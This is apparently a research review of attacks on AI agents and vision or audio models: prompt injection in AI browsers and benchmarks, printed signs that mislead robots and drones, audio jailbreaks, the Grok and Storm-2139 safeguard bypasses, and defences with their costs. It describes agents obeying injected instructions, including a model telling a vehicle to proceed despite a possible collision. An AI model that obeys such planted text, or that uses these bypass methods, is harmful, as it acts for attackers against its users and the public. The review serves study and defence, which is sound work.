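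Brave reported the problem to Fellou's developer on 20 August and to Perplexity on 1 October, and published both cases on 21 October. Its post includes no reply from either company and mentions no fix. Brave had a commercial interest in the subject because it competes with both companies and was developing its own browsing agent, as Chaikin and Sahib had explained in *Agentic Browser Security*. But the post describes the problem as affecting all AI browsers.

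These demonstrations establish that the attacks can work on real products. They don't measure how often, which takes a controlled test.

### Instructions in plain view

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) displayed the instructions openly, assuming that the user had left the agent to work alone and nobody was watching the screen. They built imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, with 306 test cases in total. The instructions, such as to change files or send out private data, appeared as pop-ups on the first three sites and as messages on the other two. The researchers used a majority vote of three judge models to determine whether the agent had completed the attacker's task, and the result matched human labels 95% of the time.

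The table shows attack success rates in per cent for some of the agents.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

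The whole-computer agents worked from screenshots. The browser agents could also find the instructions in the page's code, so their results don't show how much the visual input mattered.

Cao and colleagues attribute the whole-computer agents' lower rates to Anthropic's defences, which the browser agents lacked. The Amazon results fit this explanation. But on Messenger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with the defences than without them, and on email there was almost no difference. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases, so the comparison can't isolate the defences' effect.

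The results depended heavily on the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when it was replying to emails, but in only 16.7% when it was summarising them. This is probably because an instruction to send something fits better when the model is already writing messages. Attackers could therefore do much better than these averages if they can guess what an agent is likely to be doing, which is fairly easy to guess when the agent works in an email inbox.

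### Developers' own results

The models in VPI-Bench are now old, and Anthropic has reported large improvements since. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that combined and adapted known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For three other models, the success rate fell from 12.0–13.8% to 1.9–2.4%. The improved safeguards therefore made more difference than the choice of model.

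Those rates are shares of all the attacks tried on a model, so they understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, though the true figure could be much lower.

Repeated attempts made attacks on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, much more likely to succeed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, every attempt failed, even without safeguards. An agent that works through a screen may be harder to protect, but the two settings also differed in other ways.

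Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did far better. The Decoder reports that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded. If the scenarios were independent, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Even a small risk to each user could lead to many successful attacks across millions of tasks. In a general prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

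These tests mix many kinds of prompt injection, so a low overall rate doesn't show how well a model resists instructions in pictures specifically.

### Signs that mislead robots and vehicles

The idea of misleading a vision system with a written label predates AI agents. In 2021, OpenAI found that photographs of handwritten text could often fool CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words. The Decoder reported at the time that CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when a note on the apple read "iPod". OpenAI called this a typographic attack and noted that it required only pen and paper.

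Later models still have this weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 vision-language models. CLIP could only misidentify an object, but a model that controls a vehicle can also follow the text as an instruction.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs that would mislead models in three simulated tasks: a drone choosing an empty rooftop for an emergency landing, a drone identifying a police car, and a car choosing its next manoeuvre. The table shows the percentage of times the model made the attacker's choice on pictures that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs.

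| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding a police car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |

InternVL often made the dangerous choice even when no sign was present, so its final rates overstate the signs' effect. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead on new pictures because it reads text better.

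The researchers also printed signs for a test in which another vehicle blocked a small robot car's path. GPT-4o told the car to go forward in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. In one explanation, GPT-4o noted a possible collision but still treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

The words mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task, optimising the colours around poorly chosen words misled GPT-4o 6.3% of the time. Well-chosen words in plain black and white misled it 25.5% of the time, and optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%.

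This attacker knew the operator's instructions to the model and could practise on the model beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker without most of these advantages, who didn't know what the user would ask and couldn't test signs on the target system. The paper reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation across ten models, and over 80% on a real ground vehicle. Models were also more likely to follow text addressed to the name they had been given.

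Burbano and colleagues compared their signs with no sign, so they could not tell whether any text would have distracted the models. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) included a harmless note as a control in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed toy fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note, then asked three models to plan where a robot arm should put an item. The harmless note never produced the attacker's result. The 20 hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B.

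The researchers ran 5,670 trials, but they sent each combination of photograph, command and model ten times with randomness turned down, so the number of separate tests is closer to 567. No robot arm moved in any of the trials.

Notes that only labelled a basket or an area never worked, but those claiming to come from the operator, the control system or a safety procedure succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command. False claims of authority were also among the most effective cues in the shopping and hiring experiments.

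Gemini followed the notes more often when the robot received clearer instructions. It followed them in 21.3% of trials when the command named only the correct basket, and in 41.2% when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule. Notes containing a different rule worked only when the command included the sorting rule, perhaps because they then had a rule to replace.

In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. The models read the notes, but the required answer format put the explanation after the decision, so the explanation may only justify a decision already made.

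The researchers also argue that Qwen resisted mainly because it paid less attention to text, and that more prominent notes might work better. They write that Qwen always obeyed when it mentioned a note, but also report that it mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks. Qwen therefore seems to have resisted at least some attacks because of the note's content.

An attack on a robot can work without words. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used a computed pattern against a model that turns camera images directly into movements. When the researchers put the printed pattern in view of a real robot arm, the arm moved to a set position and stopped. It resumed its task when they removed the pattern.

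When attackers had access to the model's weights, the attack succeeded every time in the main tests. Without that access, printed patterns succeeded 79.3% of the time, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary patch, so the pattern added about 40 points. A filter that looks for written instructions would miss this attack.

### Hidden commands in sound

Sound could reach an agent through a video it plays, a phone call or a loudspeaker in the room. Researchers have studied audio attacks much less than image attacks. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. They trace the idea of hiding instructions in images or audio to work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2023. The abstract of a talk on image scaling at Black Hat Europe in 2025 lists audio transformations as another way to deliver a prompt injection, but it names only products that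 the speakers attacked through images. Trail of Bits also leaves voice AI to future work.

When an agent transcribes speech, a hidden command has to appear in the transcript, where an operator can look for it, but an agent that takes in sound directly might react to a command that never appears in writing.

For the strongest spoken jailbreaks, attackers needed dozens of tries and had to see the model's replies. But someone who hides a command in a video usually can't see how the agent responds, and may get only one chance.

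## What misuse has been documented outside the laboratory?

In the largest documented case, in late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images. They probably made millions of them. Microsoft has sued a network that it accuses of selling stolen access to AI services for similar purposes. Two chatbots, Microsoft's Tay and an earlier version of Grok, posted racially inflammatory material after people interfered with them. The companies and regulators involved don't describe anyone exploiting differences in how a model treats groups of people.

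An incident is reasonably well documented if the company has admitted it, a regulator has made a finding, a court filing alleges it or an established news organisation has reported it. This standard excludes researchers' demonstrations, even on real products. The four kinds of source aren't equally strong. A complaint contains one side's allegations, which a court may reject. A company's admission is good evidence that something happened but weaker evidence of why, since the company has an interest in who gets the blame. In all four incidents, the company blamed deliberate abuse.

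### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay predates modern language models. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 with the persona of a young American woman. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, and that it eventually produced its own. Microsoft deleted the worst posts and took Tay offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site.

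Microsoft apologised for its chatbot Tay in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Peter Lee, the executive who wrote the post, blamed a coordinated attack by some users that exploited a vulnerability. He said Microsoft had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot before launch.

Lee also wrote that Microsoft had expected Tay to improve as it interacted with more people. If hostile users changed what Tay later said to others, they planted a bias in it, much as an attacker does by poisoning training data. They needed no lasting bias if they only abused a feature to make Tay repeat their words. eWeek describes both kinds of behaviour, but it's unclear how much each contributed. Tay's posts harmed the people they demeaned, but there is no sign that the attackers chose those people because Tay's filters protected them less.

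### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary got a discussion of violence against white farmers. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted. xAI did not answer reporters' questions for more than a day.

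The company then said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday reported that an xAI employee had made the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI said the change had circumvented its code review process and promised additional checks.

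On this account, someone was able to plant a bias because access control failed. The model followed its operator's instructions, as it was supposed to, so nobody had to trick it. Because the bias was in a piece of text rather than in the model's weights, it was far easier to remove than one planted through training data.

Almost all of this account relies on xAI's own statements. The company has not publicly established a motive, and according to The Decoder, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February 2025. xAI later published Grok's instructions, so outsiders can check the current version, but they can't tell from it who altered an earlier one.

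### Sexualised images made with Grok

The most detailed account of the image case is *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), in which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada applies the country's federal privacy law. From about April 2025, users could ask Grok's account on X to edit images. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that better preserved a person's likeness. On 23 and 24 December, the company added an edit button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted.

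Users quickly began turning those pictures into sexualised deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. xAI and X say they started investigating on 28 December. The same day, Grok's account posted an apology for an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing.

The usual estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, which examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had generated. It estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

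The figure for children depends on a small part of the sample. If the group simply scaled up its results, the number of such images it found was:

20,000 × 23,000 ÷ 4,600,000 = 100

Chance alone would make a count of 100 uncertain by about 20% either way, and judging age from a generated picture adds more error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 child abuse images, but the estimate does not support treating that figure as a minimum. News reports cited by the Canadian regulator gave a lower total of 1.8 million sexualised images for the same period. The regulator took no position on the number but concluded that such images were present, and the companies did not deny this.

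#### Who the images targeted

Women were the main targets. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified about 2% of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. That share is four times what the other study implied, but it includes 18-year-olds and apparently isn't limited to sexualised images.

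Public figures appeared in 6% of the images. The study identified more than 350 of them, about a third of whom were political figures.

These figures show whom users chose to target, but they don't show that Grok protected women less than men. A model that granted every request would produce the same pattern if most requests were about women. Testing for unequal protection would also require data on the requests Grok refused.

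#### Were the safeguards bypassed or missing?

xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and now calls SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that users deliberately circumvented its safeguards. The companies told the Canadian regulator that these "adversarial users" had replaced explicit wording with innocuous-sounding terms. If so, at least some of them used a simple kind of jailbreak.

xAI said it already had filters on requests and outputs, some of which looked for key words, along with lists of known child abuse images. Rewording a request is an obvious way past a key-word filter, and a list of known images is little help against a new one. xAI's own privacy assessment had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a low risk. It had not separately assessed Grok's account on X, where the results were public by default and most of the reported abuse took place.

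Grok was also meant to allow some sexual content. Its "spicy" mode turned generated images into sexualised video clips. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a January post in which Musk says Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not real ones. Enforcing that rule requires determining whether a person is real, which is harder than refusing all nudity.

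In a Reuters test in early February, after xAI had added new restrictions, Grok still generated sexualised images of people when users explicitly warned that the subjects did not consent, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. This is difficult to reconcile with the company's explanation, because the users had not disguised the problem with their requests.

Oregon alleges in its lawsuit that Grok lacked adequate filters, testing before release and outside evaluation. Vergnolle goes further, arguing that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them. The Canadian finding is more moderate and probably closer to the truth: some safeguards existed but were insufficient, and the companies launched the feature without properly assessing the risk. The number of images made within days of the new button appearing supports the finding that the safeguards were insufficient.

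It's less clear whether this case demonstrates the weakness measured in experiments on image inputs, where a model refuses a typed request but answers when part of it is in a picture. Grok's users supplied a picture, but by the companies' account they evaded the filters through their wording. The filters might have failed in the same way without a photograph.

#### What the companies changed

On 8 January, xAI blocked Grok's account on X from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. xAI extended the block to its other Grok services on 14 January. The Canadian regulator considered the response too slow because it took more than ten days and potentially millions of images were involved.

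The restrictions seem to have helped. By 13 and 14 January, close to 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal clothing, down from over half. X told the regulator in March that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but didn't make clear which total had halved. xAI provided no figures for its separate app and website.

Oregon's Department of Justice says nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children identified by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were still publicly accessible a week or more later.

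### Regulators and courts

In June 2026, Canada's regulator concluded that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's images without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The companies argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. The regulator disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The British, European and state cases were still unresolved in early December 2026.

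The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies declined but agreed to other measures, including an annual audit by an outside firm. The regulator treated the complaint as unresolved because the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked. In its announcement, it called for the power to impose fines and issue binding orders.

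Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. In an October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content but made no finding on them. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the law doesn't let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images.

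The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder, and opened its own investigation in January. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had mentioned Grok. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether new rules will achieve more than enforcing the existing ones.

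On 16 January 2026, the California Attorney General demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of the images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Attorneys general from more than two dozen states and territories made similar demands (DC Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*). They also asked xAI to let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content.

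Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, on 23 November. Both rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total could depend heavily on what the courts count as a violation.

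More than a dozen individuals have also sued, including people who say Grok made sexual images of them as minors. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato is suing over images of her, and the company argues that obviously fictitious content can't breach anyone's privacy. KQED reports that xAI has asked the judge in a proposed class action in California to move the case to Texas and pause it during related criminal proceedings. SpaceX has sued at least two people, alleging that they misused Grok to create child sexual abuse material.

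### Storm-2139

The attackers made a more obvious effort in Microsoft's case against the network it calls Storm-2139. In December 2024, the company sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced that the company had amended the complaint to name the main developers of the network's tools. These tools were designed to bypass the safeguards of AI services, including one through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

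According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, the network worked roughly like this:

1. Members collected customers' login credentials that had become publicly available.
2. They used the credentials to enter AI services as if they were those customers.
3. They altered what the services could do and got around the built-in safety measures.
4. They resold the access, with detailed instructions for making illicit content.

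The content included intimate images of people who had not consented, many of them celebrities. The customers whose credentials the network used were victims too.

The credential theft was a failure of access control, unrelated to how a model handles images. The network still had to get past the safeguards, which Microsoft says took deliberate effort. The existence of specialised tools supports that, but Hackread's description doesn't establish whether the tools defeated the model's own refusals or changed the filters around it. A jailbreak that works through an ordinary chat window is a different weakness from one that requires altering the service.

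Security Affairs quotes Microsoft as saying it withheld the celebrities' names, the images and the prompts to protect the victims and prevent further circulation. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders can't check how the bypass worked or which groups the network targeted most. The allegations also come from a civil complaint, and Microsoft has an interest in showing that its safeguards were hard to bypass.

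### Why the record may be thin

A short list of cases could mean that attacks are rare, that operators seldom detect them or that companies keep them private. As a simple approximation:

recorded cases = attacks × share detected × share of those disclosed

The number of recorded incidents is a poor guide to how often attacks occur unless readers also know what share of attacks operators detect and what share of those they disclose. In a hypothetical example, if operators detected 1% of 10,000 attacks and disclosed 5% of those, there would be five recorded cases. There would also be five if only five attacks occurred and operators detected and disclosed them all.

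Some of the attacks studied in laboratories may really be rare, because criminals have easier options. In January 2026, someone who wanted a sexualised image of a stranger could get one with a stolen login or a reworded request, without computing changes to pixels or trying hundreds of versions of a recording.

The evidence of poor detection is stronger. When the Canadian regulator asked how many harmful deepfakes Grok had generated, xAI said it had no reliable way to provide that figure for its standalone service. X could say only that it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. Researchers could estimate the total on X because Grok's account posted its results publicly, but images from the standalone service stay private unless the user shares them.

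The May 2025 change to Grok was easy to notice because thousands of people could see the chatbot answer a question about baseball with a discussion of South African politics. A bias planted in a hiring system would be much harder to spot, because each applicant sees only one decision and nobody outside the company can compare decisions across applicants.

Official reports of abuse are also an uncertain measure of misuse. Oregon says in its complaint that reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X to the US national clearing house rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The state treats the increase as evidence of weak safeguards, but some of it may reflect better detection, because both companies began searching for such material on 28 December. X's reports also aren't limited to material made with Grok. Oregon adds that fewer than 13,500 of the more than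 135,000 reports xAI had submitted since the start of 2025 were initially actionable, because the others lacked information that investigators needed.

Public knowledge of misuse depends largely on companies disclosing it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes Microsoft's own posts among its reports on Tay and Storm-2139. News articles about Storm-2139 draw on Microsoft's announcement, so they aren't independent sources. If a company blocked a similar network without announcing it, the database might have no record of it.

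None of these cases involved an automated voice or face check, so they provide no evidence about how often criminals defeat one. Attacks on such checks are also hard to confirm. When a system accepts an impostor, it logs a successful match, as it would for the real customer. The bank may discover the fraud weeks later without knowing whether the thief used a cloned voice, a stolen password or a call to a helpful employee. A scam in which a cloned voice persuades a person to send money isn't evidence of a defeated check, because no machine had to accept the voice. To confirm an attack, the operator would have to trace a known fraud to a particular check and publish the result, and other criminals would then learn that the check can fail.

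## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No defence tested so far stops all of these attacks. Retraining has produced the largest gains. Four small retrained models refused about 99% of harmful requests that came with images. Output filters cover the widest range of attacks because they check only the answer, but a persistent attacker can often get past them. Neither defence does much to stop an agent from taking harmful actions, so operators also need to limit what agents may do. Few experiments measure how often a defence makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the drawbacks are less certain than the benefits.

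### Input checks and added instructions

An input check examines a request before the model runs, for example by looking for forbidden words or comparing a picture with a list of known ones. It takes little computation and avoids running the model on requests it blocks. But it has to recognise a harmful request in whatever form the attacker chooses. According to xAI, users got past Grok's filters with innocuous-sounding words. A filter that reads only typed text will miss a request written in a picture.

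Operators can also add a standing instruction to every request. Lee and Seong proposed one called BiasDefense, which tells the model to treat groups fairly. They tested it against their own attack, in which the user claims to belong to a marginalised or privileged group. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Marginalised terms, before | After | Privileged terms, before | After |
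|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 14.3 |
| Phi-mini | 43.9 | 42.1 | 38.3 | 40.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 19.7 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 19.0 |

On Llama 2, attacks succeeded less often with both sets of terms. On the other two models, the gap narrowed partly because attacks with privileged-group terms succeeded more often. On Qwen 2 the gap reversed, and attacks with those terms had a success rate 1.5 points higher. The paper says in one sentence that both rates fell on Qwen 2, but its figures contradict this.

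Lee and Seong also cite a fall in the average success rate as evidence that the models became safer overall, but Llama 2 accounts for that fall. The average of the two rates rose from 41.1% to 41.4% on Phi-mini and stayed at about 18.2% on Qwen 2. A smaller gap makes a false identity less useful to an attacker, but the model may still give just as many harmful answers.

In a timing test, BiasDefense added only 2.4% to the running time, while Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, added 44.6%. The test favoured BiasDefense because it used a Llama Guard with eight billion parameters to protect a model with only one billion. The same Llama Guard would add a smaller percentage to the running time of a larger model. The experiments used only harmful requests, so they don't show whether BiasDefense makes models refuse harmless ones.

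Added instructions can also backfire. On Llama 2, a short reminder to behave responsibly raised the success rate of attacks using marginalised-group terms from 28.1% to 33.7%. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar reminder on harmful requests with images. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate from 36.5% to 78.0% on one test set, but cut Llama 3.2 Vision's from 67.9% to 34.2% on another. With AdaShield, a more elaborate instruction, refusal rates ranged from 39.4% on LLaVA-NeXT to 92.6% on LLaVA-1.5. The second reminder and AdaShield each added less than 10 milliseconds per request, so an operator's main expense is testing whether they work on its own model.

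### Retraining on abuse of many groups

Retraining changes the model's weights, so it doesn't make later requests slower or more expensive. Brito and colleagues retrained a Llama model with about one billion parameters to see whether protection learned for some groups would extend to others. Their method, direct preference optimisation, gives the model two answers to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer was a refusal written by Gemini, and the other was the Llama model's own harmful answer.

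In one experiment, the researchers left all prompts about Native Americans out of the training data. The model's defence rate for that group still rose from 0.32 to 0.73. In another, they left out the jailbreak strategy that presents a hateful claim as a premise, which had been the most effective against this model. The defence rate against that strategy rose from 0.06 to 0.39, so most of those attacks still worked.

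These gains are large, but every preferred answer in the training was a refusal and MiJaBench contains no harmless prompts. So a model that had just learned to refuse more often would also have improved. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test for false refusals and don't know how the training affected the model's other abilities.

The same language model had also written all the attacks, so the retrained model may have learned to recognise their style. Leaving out a strategy makes that explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. The published results cover only one group and one strategy, so they don't show whether the gaps between groups closed. Adding harmless prompts about the same groups, in the same style, would help resolve most of these doubts.

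### Retraining for images

MMAligner, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, retrains a vision-language model so that harmful requests with images cross the refusal boundary. It needs only 200 pairs of requests and about six minutes on one graphics processor. In slightly simplified form, the penalty for each harmful request is:

penalty = a × ln(1 + e^(−δ)) + b × max(0, δ)²

Here δ is the distance past the boundary, and a and b are weights. The first term is large when δ is negative, where the model is likely to answer. The second term grows when training pushes the request far past the boundary, which could make the output incoherent. With the published weights of 0.5 and 0.05, the total is lowest when δ is about 1.2, on the refusal side. A separate penalty discourages changes to the internal states that harmless requests produce.

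The four repaired models refused an average of 99.8% of 772 harmful image requests left out of training. Their scores on two general tests of image understanding fell by only 1.1% and 1.6%. Halving b, which limits over-correction, left refusals nearly unchanged at 99.9% but lowered the average score on one of those tests from 70.7 to 63.8.

The judge model was instructed to count an answer as a refusal even if it only described the image or gave generic information. After the repair, LLaVA-NeXT responded to a request for help with a threatening message by describing the craft supplies in the picture. That answer is useless to an attacker, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the harm.

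The repair was less effective on unfamiliar material. On SaLAD, a set of everyday safety scenarios, the average refusal rate rose from 23.75% to 75%. MMAligner also depends on the model having learned to refuse the same harm in text. Zhang and colleagues exclude harms found only in images, such as sexual pictures, because the model may have no refusal to restore.

#### Adaptive attacks on the repair

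Zhang and colleagues also attacked the repaired models with full knowledge of the defence. The table shows how often, in per cent, each attack produced a coherent harmful answer.

| Model | Internal state pushed back | Image altered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20 | 5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0 | 0 |

An attacker needs control of the running model to push its internal state back across the boundary, and could also use that control to retrain or replace the model. Altering the image is more realistic, since an attacker could compute the altered image on a copy of the model and then send it to a service.

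The low success rates for altered images are encouraging, but every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 requests per model, so a 5% rate would be a single success. The search for each image was also brief, and it was designed to move the model's internal state away from refusal, not to directly make a harmful answer more likely. A longer or more direct search might succeed more often. The adaptive tests didn't include new kinds of picture, such as riddles, which an attacker with only a chat window could try.

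Later training can unintentionally weaken the repair. After the researchers trained the repaired models on 1,000 ordinary image requests, average refusals of harmful requests fell to 83%. Refusals fell to 44% and 40% in models protected by two other training methods, so MMAligner's protection lasted better. Someone who deliberately trained a model to comply with harmful requests would probably do more damage.

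### Correcting internal states while the model runs

Other defences leave the weights unchanged and adjust the model's internal states during each request. Zhang and colleagues tested four that shift those states along a single direction. Average refusal rates for harmful image requests reached 56% to 63%, but scores on one test of image understanding fell by 21% to 32%. The researchers used their own versions of these methods, all at the same strength, so careful tuning might improve the results.

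For speech, MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025) describes SPIRIT, a defence developed by two doctoral students at the Abu Dhabi university. They attacked two open models with small computed changes to recordings, succeeding 76% to 82% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 89% to 93% on LLaMA-Omni. The most successful version of SPIRIT works roughly like this:

1. The defender finds the units inside the model whose values change most when an attacker alters a recording.
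2. For each new recording, the system removes noise and estimates the values those units would have had without the attack.
3. The system substitutes those values while the model processes the original recording.

On Qwen2-Audio, replacing 5% to 20% of the units in the language model stopped nearly 99% of the attacks. The model's score for conversational usefulness stayed at about 6.8, the same as without a defence, while noise removal alone lowered it to 6.28. But each request took about three times as long, which could be a serious problem for a voice assistant.

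The test behind the 99% figure classified answers by looking for stock phrases such as "Sure", so some malformed answers counted as safe. It also used recordings that had already succeeded against the unprotected model, so it doesn't show how SPIRIT would handle an attack adapted to it.

SPIRIT also can't make a model safer than it is with clean speech, because it is designed to recover clean speech. MBZUAI reports that both models refused harmful requests in clean recordings. But in JALMBench, LLaMA-Omni often answered plain spoken requests for harmful help, and removing noise would do little to prevent that.

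### Filters on the answer

An output filter can check a model's reply whether the request arrived as text, a coded picture or a distorted recording. The model has to interpret the request to give a useful answer, and it normally replies in ordinary language, so the filter doesn't have to decode the attacker's input.

Azulay and colleagues tested a small filter, with 600 million parameters, on answers to their coded-picture attack. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. The researchers attribute its misses partly to its size and partly to errors by the judge models that had labelled the answers harmful.

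This is good evidence that a text filter can catch harm from a visual attack, but refusals are an easy test for false alarms. A harmless answer about medicines or the history of a weapon would be harder to classify. An attacker could also ask the model to encode its reply, as Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt did in their 2023 experiment, and a filter that couldn't decode the reply might miss the harmful content.

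#### Five defences for speech

Peng and colleagues compared output filters with added instructions on 12 audio-language models. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent. The first three defences are instructions adapted from work on other kinds of model, and the last two are output filters. The final column averages plain requests and all eight attacks.

| Defence | Plain speech | Persuasive rewording | Combined sound edits | Automated rewriting | Average |
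|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 96.2 | 53.7 |
| JailbreakBench instruction | 11.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 43.7 |
| FigStep instruction | 9.2 | 74.6 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 40.5 |
| AdaShield instruction | 9.4 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 34.1 |
| Azure filter | 12.6 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama Guard filter | 0.4 | 82.1 | 72.9 | 81.0 | 35.7 |

(The paper appears to mislabel some columns of its defence results. The figures for combined sound edits are those that match the attack's success rate without a defence.)

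Llama Guard stopped nearly all the harmful answers to plain requests but far fewer of those from the strongest attacks. Repeated attempts probably explain much of the difference. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful answers, and 20 of an attacker's 40 rewordings get the model to produce one. If the filter's mistakes are independent:

chance that at least one answer gets through = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

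Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, but a filter that works well on single answers can still fail against a persistent attacker. It does make the attacker work harder. On requests where the attack still succeeded, Llama Guard raised the average number of attempts by 118.6% across three attacks that use many tries, compared with 63.8% for AdaShield and 16% for the JailbreakBench instruction. Limits on repeated requests would make those extra attempts harder.

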